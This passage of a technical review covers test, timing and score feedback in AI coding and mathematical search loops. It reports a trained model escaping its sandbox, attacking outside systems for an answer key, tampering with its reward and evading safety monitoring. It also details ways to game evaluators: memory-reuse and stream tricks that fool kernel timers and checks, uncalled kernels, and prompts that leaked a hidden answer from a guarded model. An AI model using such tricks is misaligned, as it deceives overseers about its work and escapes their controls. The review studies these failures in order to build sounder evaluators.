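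The model learned to exploit them. In simulated security exercises, it also broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. It would tamper with its own reward, and it would give dangerous advice if a grader would approve of that advice. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its written reasoning during these episodes focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

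The same model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no high reward for misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. It still tended to do whatever the score required when it could see that it was being scored.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a more alarming result from an earlier Anthropic study. After researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it in real programming environments, it began to deceive and sabotage more generally. It is unclear why the results differ. A commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may see beating a grader as part of the exercise rather than as a sign of its character. The commentary calls the newer result potentially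 "incredibly great news" because the misbehaviour seems confined to graded tasks.

A model's good behavior in conversation offers little reassurance about software repair. A loop that runs a test suite and reports the failures is clearly a graded task, so a model that behaves well in conversation but badly on graded tasks would behave badly in the loop.

Qi and colleagues compared their model with the checkpoint where training started, which never carried out unauthorised attacks in the simulations. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of flaws in the training environments from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. Separating them would require a second model with the same amount of training in sound environments. If that model did not learn to carry out such attacks, the rewarded exploits would be the cause, and training on tests would not necessarily lead to them.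 It would also help to test such models on more than code. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies how rewarding misbehaviour affects models that have had character training, uses both parts of *ImpossibleBench* and School of Reward Hacks, a collection of 1,073 tasks, only 100 of which involve coding.

### How much tests still help

Despite these problems, tests are a useful signal overall, and in some settings they are the main reason a repair loop works at all. In *ROSTrans* (2026), models convert robot software from the first version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework, to the second. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each passed 12 of the 108 tasks. After three rounds of repair with feedback from running the code, they passed 53 and 51, respectively.

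Extra attempts alone would not explain such a gain. In five runs without feedback, all the tested models together solved only 23 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 53 with feedback, so at least 30 of those were tasks that no model had solved in those runs. The loop therefore raised p as well as the number of attempts. Some of the 53 may be false acceptances, because the tests that provide the feedback also measure success, but these are unlikely to account for most of a fourfold increase.

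Most passes also seem to be legitimate when a capable model works on ordinary tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to read all 500 runs in which the largest released model passed a task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 24 of the runs (4.8%) had exploited something in the environment. Counting those as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. The true number of exploits could be higher, since the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed many bad passes. Still, 4.8% is far below GPT-5's 76% on impossible repairs, where no legitimate pass was possible.

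The 24 cases came from 10 of the 89 tasks, which suggests that repairing a few bad environments can remove much of the problem. Similarly, in its investigation of security incidents, Anthropic tentatively credits updated training environments with making biased reasoning less common across its production models, though it could not find a single root cause.

Stronger test suites help prevent fixes that work only on the tested inputs, as the drop from 33.7% to 5.8% in *Accepted but Wrong* shows. They may help less than expected in training. In Zhang's experiment with small models, much larger test suites barely improved held-out results.

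A reliable checker also doesn't guarantee that more training will help. In *LegoEnv* (2026), a system that builds practice tasks for agents that use software tools, checks confirmed that reference solutions earned the reward and that doing nothing did not. After a model was trained on 1,516 of these environments, its pass rate on other tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40, a gain too small to be statistically significant, and then stopped improving. The training reward kept rising as the model continued to adapt to the practice tasks.

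Adding tests also can't catch a copied answer, which passes any correct suite, or fix a test that is itself wrong. These faults are hard to find by inspection, and the *Avalon-M1* project first found many of them in the model's own attempts, not in code review. It also found 16 environments in which a constant answer, or one that repeated the input, earned much of the score.

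## Speed measurements as feedback for GPU programs

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs in thousands of parallel copies, each on its own piece of the data. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels, so a faster kernel speeds up every use of the network. Most researchers write networks in PyTorch, a Python library with ready-made kernels. Few people have the skill to write better ones in Nvidia's CUDA or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. Judging a kernel looks much easier, because a computer can compare its output with that of PyTorch's kernel and time both kernels.

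Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, built a benchmark from 250 PyTorch tasks, which range from single operations to whole networks. The usual score for a kernel is its speed-up,

speed-up = baseline time / kernel time

and a kernel gets it only if its outputs match PyTorch's on sample inputs within a tolerance. KernelBench reports the share of kernels that are correct and faster than the baseline by more than a chosen factor.

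### How a weak check changes the winner

Suppose PyTorch takes 10 ms for a task and a loop has found two faster kernels.

| Program | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch baseline | 10 ms | 1x |
| Kernel that does all the work | 5 ms | 2x |
| Kernel that skips half the work | 2 ms | 5x |

If the check catches the missing half, the loop returns the 5 ms kernel. Otherwise, it returns the 2 ms kernel and reports a larger speedup. In software repair, a wrong program that passes the tests scores the same as a correct one, but here it can score higher because skipping work saves time.

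A loose tolerance alone can let a kernel pass a correctness check without doing the computation. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that runs 50 to 300 experiments per task, compares outputs in five trials with a tolerance of 0.01. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 10,000 ordinary random inputs, the shares average 0.0001 and the largest is around 0.003, so a kernel that returns only zeros is within 0.01 of every correct value.

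*The FM Agent* (2025) tightens KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, which would catch the zeros. The tighter tolerance could also reject legitimate kernels that compute in half precision, because numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart in that 16-bit format.

The test inputs can also fail to reveal the skipped work. If skipping it changes the result for only one input in ten, the 2 ms kernel passes five random tests with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Its average score is then 0.59 × 5 = 2.95, still above the correct kernel's 2. With nine tests, the average falls to 1.94. Nine tests would therefore be enough for a training method that responds to average reward, but a loop that keeps its best accepted program would keep the 2 ms kernel if it passed even once.

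### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. As *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes, the system's language models translated a PyTorch task into a CUDA kernel and used error messages to revise it until its output matched the original's. They then proposed faster versions after seeing up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and measurements of where the time went.

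The median speed-up was a modest 1.34x over all 250 tasks and 1.52x over the 186 where the kernel at least matched PyTorch. The speed-ups that made headlines were much larger. Sakana claimed on its project page a speed-up of 381x for instance normalisation, which rescales the values in each image, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

The second figure is suspicious. Skipping the zeros in a product of two such matrices cuts the multiplications to about a sixth, which explains a speed-up of only about 6x. The remaining factor of 25 would have to come from PyTorch using the hardware very badly, or from a kernel that did not do the multiplication.

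Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed gains, and Sakana published a correction within days. According to the correction, quoted in Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the evaluation and promised a revised paper.

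The statement gives no further details of the exploit, but *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a pattern that fits it. PyTorch's version runs first and leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. The candidate kernel then computes nothing. Because the evaluator reads the candidate's output from the same place in memory, it gets PyTorch's answer and passes a kernel that took almost no time.

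According to Halfacree's article, Sakana had found a similar problem before the announcement and thrown out some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Fixing that loophole evidently left others open. According to a Nikkei Asia headline reproduced in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha put the real gain nearer 10% to 100%, or about 1.1x to 2x.

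### Correct answers to badly chosen tasks

Seven months after the announcement, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called robust-kbench in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They also ran a newer version of their system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13x, or 1.49x without the tasks they considered flawed.

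The two "cheating" kernels that Lange and colleagues print suggest that cheating does not explain the whole difference. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies as usual, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations for matrices of size 4,096. The kernel instead multiplies each row by one number, which takes about 17 million operations, and it ran 51 times faster. This is a better algorithm for the task as stated. The speed-up is misleading mainly because a programmer could get much of it by rewriting one line of PyTorch.

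The printed code has a bug that a benchmark with one fixed input size can miss. The kernel processes columns in blocks of 128 and writes zeros for columns past the end of the row. With 4,000 columns, the last block extends 96 columns too far. Those positions in memory belong to the start of the next row, so the kernel can overwrite correct results there.

The other kernel ran 123 times faster. Its task is to perform a computationally heavy convolution, average the result down to one number per position and apply softmax to that number alone. Softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is a constant, and the kernel simply writes that constant. Its code still contains loops for the convolution but never uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

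This kernel also gives the right output for every ordinary input, so testing it on more of them would never reveal the problem. The fault is in the task, which was meant to reward a fast convolution but can be solved without one because its output doesn't depend on the input. The Stanford lab fixed this kind of task by changing the order of the operations so that the output does depend on the input.

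Lange and colleagues' filters exclude 88 of the 200 tasks, most of them only because Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the PyTorch version inefficient. The Stanford lab, however, kept some redundant operations because real programs contain them. By that reasoning, part of the drop from 3.13x to 1.49x comes from discarding legitimate gains.

robust-kbench checks each kernel with several input shapes and starting values, and some of its tasks include the backward pass, the calculation of gradients used in training. The best kernels were up to 2.5x faster than ordinary PyTorch in the forward pass and gained less in the backward pass. But the loop still optimised speed for a single shape. On shapes it had not timed, the kernels for two simpler operations lost some of their advantage, while the one for a larger network block kept it. Correctness on several inputs is therefore not enough if the user also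 needs speed on several inputs.

### Programs that defeat the timer

A kernel can produce correct output and still make its measured time misleadingly short. A GPU keeps separate queues of work, called streams. If the evaluator times one stream and the kernel does its work on another, the measured time is nearly zero. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) groups such tricks by whether they use parallel queues, reuse stored results or tamper with the evaluation code. It runs each kernel inside a real AI framework, with the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

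Physical limits provide an easy check on any measured time. The Stanford lab calculates the minimum time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format on an Nvidia H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms at the chip's top speed, and moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms, so a measured time below 0.138 ms must be wrong. This check rules out only impossible times. The 2 ms kernel in the earlier example would pass if the full task could in principle run in 1 ms.

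Very short tasks distort the score even without cheating, because starting a kernel also takes time. If a task takes 13 microseconds and 10 of them are start-up, doubling the speed of the actual work gives a speed-up of only 1.13x. The lab therefore enlarged the inputs, which raised one task's running time from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cheat when the reinforcement learning reward includes speed. Their models wrote Triton kernels over three rounds of feedback. One common trick was to write a kernel but never call it, which satisfied a rule that the code must contain one. In one case, the program also skipped the real computation when PyTorch was in training mode, which was the default.

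Their fix is a check that records which Triton kernels run and marks a program as wrong if none does. During training with this check, the share of programs that cheated fell from about 20% to about 3% on KernelBench's second level, which consists of short sequences of operations. On the first level, which consists of single operations, the finished model cheated in 1.7% of programs and AutoTriton, an earlier model, in about 10%. Without the check, training stopped improving the model after about 50 steps. These rates count only the tricks that the check can recognise, so the true rates may be higher.

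Liu and colleagues also cap the speed-up in the reward at 3x, to limit the damage from timing errors. Their basic reward for a correct program is 1 plus the speed-up. In the example above, the correct kernel would earn 3, and the cap would reduce the incomplete kernel's reward from 6 to 4. The incomplete kernel would still earn more, but by 1 instead of 3. A cap of 1.5x would give both kernels the same reward, but then running faster than 6.7 ms would not increase the reward.

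*CUDA-L1* (2025) also smooths sudden jumps in reward, and it has a second model inspect the code behind them. It gives that model the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known hacks. The reported speed-ups average 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x and a maximum of 120x. The median is the better guide to what a user can expect, because a single 120x result among 250 tasks adds almost 0.5 to the average.

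More recent systems run their checks in a set order. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) rejects code that bypasses the Triton kernel before running anything, and measures speed only after every correctness test has passed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviews finished collections of kernels, starting with the fastest and rejecting candidates until one passes. This order makes sense because a kernel that cheats is likely to be among the fastest.

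### Lazy programs

Liu and colleagues check that a program runs at least one Triton kernel, and the easiest way to pass is to write a trivial one. For example, a program can use its own kernel for a small summation and leave everything else to PyTorch. The program is correct and the kernel does run, but the program is about as fast as before. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation.

How little such a program can gain follows from a standard formula. If a kernel takes over a share s of the original running time and does that part k times faster, then

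total speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a kernel replaces code that takes 10% of a program's running time and makes that part 10 times faster, the whole program speeds up by only 1.10x. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have to replace code that takes at least a sixth of the running time for the program to reach 1.2x.

Liu and colleagues compare the share of programs that are correct and at least as fast as PyTorch with the share that reach 1.2x. On the second level, AutoTriton scored 30.6% and 9.2%, so 70% of its programs that at least matched PyTorch's speed fell short of 1.2x. For GPT-5 the figure was 39%. The paper doesn't report a rate for lazy programs, and these percentages overstate it because some of the programs were genuine attempts at hard tasks. AutoTriton's training also rewarded only correctness, so it didn't encourage the model to look for the slow parts.

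In Liu and colleagues' own training, which did reward speed, the share reaching 1.2x still levelled off after about 100 steps. They first suspected unstable training. Stabilising it made the learning curve smoother but did not raise the level, so they changed the reward to

R = 1 + speed-up + (time in the model's own kernels / total GPU time)

for correct programs, with 0 for the rest. In their lazy example, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time (or 0.14%, as the paper gives both values). In a better program it accounted for 86%. Suppose the first has a speed-up of 1.02x and the second 1.3x. The old reward separates them by 0.28 and the new one by 1.14. A filter also removes most programs with a low time share from the training data.

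With both changes, the share of programs reaching 1.2x rose substantially. The finished 8-billion-weight model reached it in 20.0% of cases, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning, though that gain reflects all of the training, not only these two changes.

The new term is itself a proxy, and a slow kernel can raise it. Suppose a kernel replaces an operation that took 1 ms of the original 10 ms, and the kernel takes 5 ms. The total is now 14 ms, so the speed-up is 0.71 and the time share is 0.36. The reward is 2.07, slightly more than the 2.00 for a trivial kernel that changes nothing. A kernel that slows the program can therefore score higher than one that leaves its speed unchanged, although Liu and colleagues argue that the speed-up term prevents models from gaining by writing inefficient code. The term does make a faster version of the same kernel score higher.

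### New algorithms and local tuning

When speed feedback works as intended, it mostly leads to tuning. In one run that Liu and colleagues inspected, the model wrote a kernel for layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. The first version combined several operations and was 1.04x as fast as PyTorch. After feedback, the model added an automatic search over settings such as how much data each block of threads handles, which raised the speedup to 1.21x. Better settings then raised it to 1.45x, with the method unchanged throughout.

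Fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel, is a larger change than tuning. Suppose a program adds a constant to every number in an array, sets negative results to zero and doubles the rest. If each step has its own kernel, the program reads and writes the array three times. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, so it can be up to three times as fast if moving data takes most of the time. The arithmetic stays the same, so fusion is a smaller change than a new algorithm.

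PyTorch can do much of this automatically with torch.compile, which fuses operations that ordinary PyTorch runs one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested the same models against both baselines. The table gives results for the second level.

| Model | At least 1x, ordinary PyTorch | At least 1.2x, ordinary PyTorch | At least 1x, torch.compile | At least 1.2x, torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |
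| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |

Most of the clear gains disappear against the stronger baseline, so the models mostly found improvements that a compiler also finds. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, but *KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026) similarly finds that models rarely beat automatic compilation on operations limited by arithmetic, though they can beat ordinary PyTorch by fusing operations limited by data movement.

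The two kernels with speed-ups of 51x and 123x used new algorithms. In both cases the baseline did work that algebra could remove, so the new method was immediately faster. A convolution in an ordinary task has no such work to remove, and PyTorch passes it to a library that Nvidia has heavily optimised. During training, Liu and colleagues saw their model try to write the convolution in Triton. In the better program they inspected, the model had left the convolution to the library and fused the operations around it. A first attempt at a new convolution is likely to be slower than the library's, so a loop that scores every attempt by speed gives the model little incentive to keep working on it.

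## Numerical scores as feedback in mathematical program search

In some mathematical problems, one short calculation can both check a result and score it, whereas a GPU kernel needs separate checks for correctness and speed. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points that fit in a grid with three positions per dimension if no three may lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. A computer can check every line and score the result by counting its points.

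In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used such scores to guide a language model in a method called evolutionary program search. Each prompt contained some of the higher-scoring programs so far, and the model wrote variations on them. An evaluator then ran each new program and scored the object it built. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) recounts that FunSearch built cap sets that beat the best known bounds and found better rules for packing items into bins. According to *LLaMEA* (van Stein and Bäck, 2024), which describes a similar system for writing optimisation algorithms, FunSearch took about 2.5 million model calls.

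FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to about 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), rewrites whole files and needs only thousands of samples from the model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

Searching over programs can work better than searching over the objects themselves, because many good mathematical objects have short descriptions in code. But a model call takes far more compute than scoring one object. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly used a "search mode", in which each program is itself a search routine, so one model call can lead to millions of trials. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and it receives the score of the best object it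 finds.

### A condition checked at eleven points

Many of these problems include a condition that must hold at infinitely many points. For example, suppose the task is to find the smallest c for which

f(x) = x² − 0.9x + c

is never negative for x between 0 and 1. The evaluator checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a smaller c gets a better score.

With c = 0.2, the function equals (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5). It is zero at 0.4 and 0.5 and positive at the other nine points, so it passes. But at x = 0.45 it is −0.0025. The smallest correct c is 0.2025, which makes the function (x − 0.45)². A loop with this evaluator will select the wrong answer because it scores better than any correct one.

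The dip is tiny here only because the candidates are restricted. A program that could submit any function could subtract a million times sin²(10πx), a term that is zero at all eleven points and rises to a million between them.

One fix is to bound the function between the points. The slope of f is never steeper than 1.1 on this interval. If the points are 0.01 apart, every x is within 0.005 of one of them, so f can be at most 1.1 × 0.005 = 0.0055 lower than at the nearest point. An evaluator that requires f to be at least 0.0055 at every point will never accept a wrong c, but it will also reject the correct values between 0.2025 and 0.208. Points 0.001 apart would shrink this range to about a tenth of its width.

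Exact arithmetic removes the range. This function is never negative if 0.9² − 4c is at most zero, and an evaluator that works in fractions gets exactly zero when c = 81/400. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a rounding error could put the result slightly above or below zero.

A third option is to let programs submit only functions that are straight between neighbouring points, so that the eleven original checks are enough.

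### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. The causes they list include discrete checks of conditions such as positivity.

It happened in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself for every shift between 0 and 1. Programs could submit any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the integration method misjudged them. Georgiev and colleagues did not rerun the problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths. With that restriction, AlphaEvolve had improved the earlier bounds on several related problems. The restriction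 works like the third repair above, because the overlap of two such functions changes linearly between whole-step shifts.

Another exploit came from the gaps between correct data points. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can have when a given share of all possible links is present. AlphaEvolve had to submit 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area below them. The search soon reached a smaller area than the one under the true curve, which mathematicians had already established.

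The true curve bulges upwards between certain densities, so a straight line can cut below it. A network of two equal groups, with links only between the groups, has half of all possible links and no triangles. With three equal groups, it has two thirds of all possible links and two ninths of all possible triangles. The line between these two points gives a triangle share of 0.111 at link density ρ = 7/12, but the true minimum there is 0.119. The search chose its points to cut off as much of the bulge as it could.

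Georgiev and colleagues fixed the evaluator by using a bound on the curve's slope. The minimum share of triangles never falls as ρ rises, and it rises at most three times as fast as ρ. Each submitted point therefore sets a ceiling on the curve. The ceiling is flat to the left of the point and rises with slope 3 to the right. The new score was the area of the region below all the ceilings. With only the two networks above, the ceiling at ρ = 7/12 is 0.222, which is loose but valid, and adding networks lowers it. With this score, the search converged to the true curve.

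For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe precautions.

| Task | Weakness of a simple evaluator | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Make seven equal cylinders all touch each other | Rounding errors when two cylinders are nearly parallel | Require all contacts to lie inside a fixed cube |
| Make many points lie on many lines | Rounding errors about whether a point is on a line | Allow only whole-number points and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts |
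| Place points so that no large group forms a convex polygon | Rounding errors when three points are almost in line | Reject points that are too close or form tiny triangles |
| Find a polygon whose vertices each have four others at equal distance | Nearly equal distances from points pushed close together | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Move the largest possible "sofa" through a corridor with two turns | Errors that build up over thousands of geometric steps | Use very small moves and count only cells that provably stay inside |

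Rounding easily causes errors in the task with points and lines. The point (0.1, 0.3) lies on the line y = 3x, but standard computer arithmetic gives 3 × 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004, so a strict check wrongly rejects the point. A tolerance would fix this case but would count near misses as contacts. Fractions avoid both errors but exclude some arrangements that don't fit on a whole-number grid.

Strict checks can also make a result look slightly worse. AlphaEvolve's sofa has an estimated volume of 1.84, but the rigorous calculation guarantees only 1.81. Even the lower figure is an improvement on the better of two earlier designs, which has an estimated volume of 1.77.

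Because strict checks are slow, a loop can use a quick check during the search and a stricter one afterwards. For a problem about polynomials on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues sampled the values at a limited number of points during the search, then tested the finished polynomials on a finer set. The second check protects the user from a false result, but the search can still use up its compute on an exploit because the stricter result never reaches the loop.

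Some tolerances are safe because a proof shows that errors within them can be corrected. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. But a mathematical argument showed that an arrangement with a total below about 10⁻²⁰ could be turned into one with no overlap.

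One exploit arose in a guessing game where the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but the search found questions that made it do so, for example by starting its answer with "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs then competed on how quickly they could get the model to reveal the function. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leaks by limiting the model to "yes" and "no", but many of its answers were wrong.

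The benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* relies on deterministic verifiers, programs that always give the same verdict on the same candidate. Persuasive wording can't change that verdict, but a search can still exploit a verifier that computes the wrong quantity, as happened every time with the straight lines in the triangle problem.

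A surprising score can come from a mistake in the researchers' analysis rather than a faulty evaluator. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which region should remain after the search ruled out everything else. AlphaEvolve's results pointed to a different boundary. The researchers then found that they had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two inequalities they conjectured from the corrected boundary.

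An evaluator can be sound and still guide the search badly. The obvious score for the cylinders, the number of touching pairs, doesn't reward moving a pair closer together. Georgiev and colleagues instead added up (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between the axes of two cylinders of radius 1. This sum is zero only when every pair touches, so both scores have the same perfect solution, but the search was faster and more successful with the sum. For seven cylinders, the sum fell to about 10⁻²³ within two hours. For eight, where a perfect solution may not exist, it never fell below 0.003.

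### One size or many

Most of these problems come in different sizes, and whoever writes the evaluator has to choose which sizes count toward the score. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. A simple pattern uses 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3.

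Suppose program A has the best tiling for n = 36 stored in its code and uses the simple pattern for every other size. Program B uses a general method that always uses two more tiles than the best tiling.

| Grid size | Best possible | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 30 | 23 |
| 36 | 45 | 45 | 47 |
| 64 | 77 | 126 | 79 |

An evaluator that scores only n = 36 will keep program A, but one that averages the scores across all three sizes will keep program B. Program B is much more useful for tiling a 2025 × 2025 grid.

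Programs like A do appear. When Georgiev and colleagues used search mode to spread points as far apart as possible on a sphere, the evolved programs often treated certain small numbers of points as special cases and then ran a general optimiser. This is reasonable if the user wants only the arrangement, which is just as good however the program found it, but less useful to someone who wants to understand the pattern.

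For that purpose they used a "generalizer mode", which asks for a program that works at any size and averages its score over many sizes. Its best results include new Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The space here is a grid of p × p × p points with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a construction of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Two other AI systems then proved the formula and checked the proof formally, which would not have been possible with a list of points for a single p.

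The generalizer mode does not always match known general constructions. In the needle problem, the task is to slide n thin triangles over each other so that they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by the mathematician Keich for fixed values of n, using arrangements that follow no visible pattern. In generalizer mode, its programs did worse than Keich's construction for large n, and they improved only after the prompt suggested that construction as a starting point.

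The scored sizes may not explain the whole difference between the two modes, because Georgiev and colleagues also changed the instructions, asking for short, readable programs that avoid black-box optimisation. The tiling problem provides better evidence about the score. The prompt specified a construction that works for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve's program produced optimal tilings for all perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other sizes, which matches what was scored rather than what the prompt specified. No comparison run scored every n, so the general problem may simply have been too hard.

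Averaging over many sizes doesn't help if all of them are too small. In one problem, the goal was to find a set of numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets were slightly better than the best known growth rate would suggest. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the sets and would vanish as p grew. Even when p is a billion, the sets have only about √p, or 32,000, members, and the relevant effects fade extremely slowly.

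They also found that showing the model less can lead to more general programs. For some problems, they scored programs on a wide range of sizes but showed the model its earlier solutions only for small n. They write that this "less is more" approach appears to encourage more fundamental ideas. One likely reason is that small solutions are often optimal and simple enough to reveal a pattern, while large ones found by trial and error have many accidental features. At least one of their examples is weaker evidence than it looks. In a puzzle about how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve found the right formula within two iterations, but the formula is famous, and the model may have recognised it even though the prompt hid the context.

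Van Stein and Bäck had a language model write general-purpose optimisers and averaged each program's score over 24 test functions, so that it could not succeed by fitting only one of them. During the search, they scored programs only on functions of five variables, but the best programs were also competitive on functions of ten and twenty variables.

*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on such optimisers, also scores how quickly a program improves. Its evaluator counts how many of a list of targets the program has reached at each of 100 checkpoints, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. With a limit of 10,000 trial solutions, a program that reaches every target at once after 100 trials scores about 0.5, while one that does so after 1,000 trials scores about 0.25, even though both end with the same answer. The score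 therefore favours methods that make rapid early progress. Because the evaluator counts trials instead of seconds, the score does not depend on the machine, unlike the timings of GPU kernels.

### Starting programs and hints

The score only partly determines which algorithm the search produces. In several of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, a hint changed the result even though the evaluator stayed the same.

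One of these concerns difference bases. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} has four members, and every whole number from 1 to 6 is the difference of two of them. Its score is 4²/6, or about 2.67, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve could not beat that record unaided. After Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction, it reached 2.6390.

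Another problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums never exceed 2 in size. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. With advice to try sequences with a multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, so the hint helped but also kept the search near a pattern that cannot reach the optimum. (The longest fully multiplicative sequence has 344.)

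In a third case, the hint contained no method. The task was to build a set in a plane of q² points while leaving out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grows like q log q. Given only the hint that about q^(3/2) points could be left out, which is far more when q is large, it immediately found constructions within a constant factor of that number and later matched it.

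To measure which parts of a prompt matter, Huang and colleagues had six open models write optimisers in an evolutionary loop and used AttnLRP to trace each piece of the generated code back to the words in the prompt. They conclude that the example program and the instruction on what to do with it (refine it or write something new) have the most influence. That is true on average, but in three of the six models the general task description had more influence per word than the instruction.

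In all six models, the score of the example program was the part with the least influence. Each token of the example code had between 3.5 and 12.5 times as much influence as a token of the score. The score still matters because it also determines which program becomes the example. In a loop of this kind, the score seems to affect new programs mainly through this selection, and telling the model that the parent program scored 0.9 rather than 0.6 seems to make little difference.

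Huang and colleagues then built a search loop that relies on strong starting programs. It begins with an existing optimisation algorithm, keeps only the best program so far, and returns to one of five existing algorithms every tenth step. They compared it with six other systems on two benchmarks with three models, allowing each system 100 programs per problem. Their loop had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of benchmark and model, and the second best in the other.

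The first benchmark gave the loop a considerable head start, because it began with the five algorithms that already performed best on each problem, while the other systems began with random search. The second benchmark is a fairer test because the loop used the same five well-known algorithms for all 24 problems. With two of the three models, its average score there was more than 20% above the best competitor's. The advantage also held on 940 new problem instances. Across both benchmarks, the loop had more wins than losses in 35 of 36 comparisons.

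Two years earlier, Van Stein and Bäck had found that example code helped the model avoid errors but could bias the search towards similar algorithms, so they used random search as their example. A strong example suits users who want a strong program quickly, while a neutral one leaves more room for a method nobody has thought of.

Feedback still mattered in Huang and colleagues' loop. Removing the best of the five algorithms worsened the results, but so did restarting every step from one of the five and ignoring the loop's own progress. In one run, they compared the code of all the programs. The 41st, which came from a newly introduced algorithm, looked little like the first 40, but later programs resembled it. The prompt had supplied the new kind of algorithm, much as the stability analysis in PDE-SHARP's prompt had supplied the hybrid solver, and the loop then built later programs from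 it because it scored better.

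## Self-written tests, placebo feedback and no feedback

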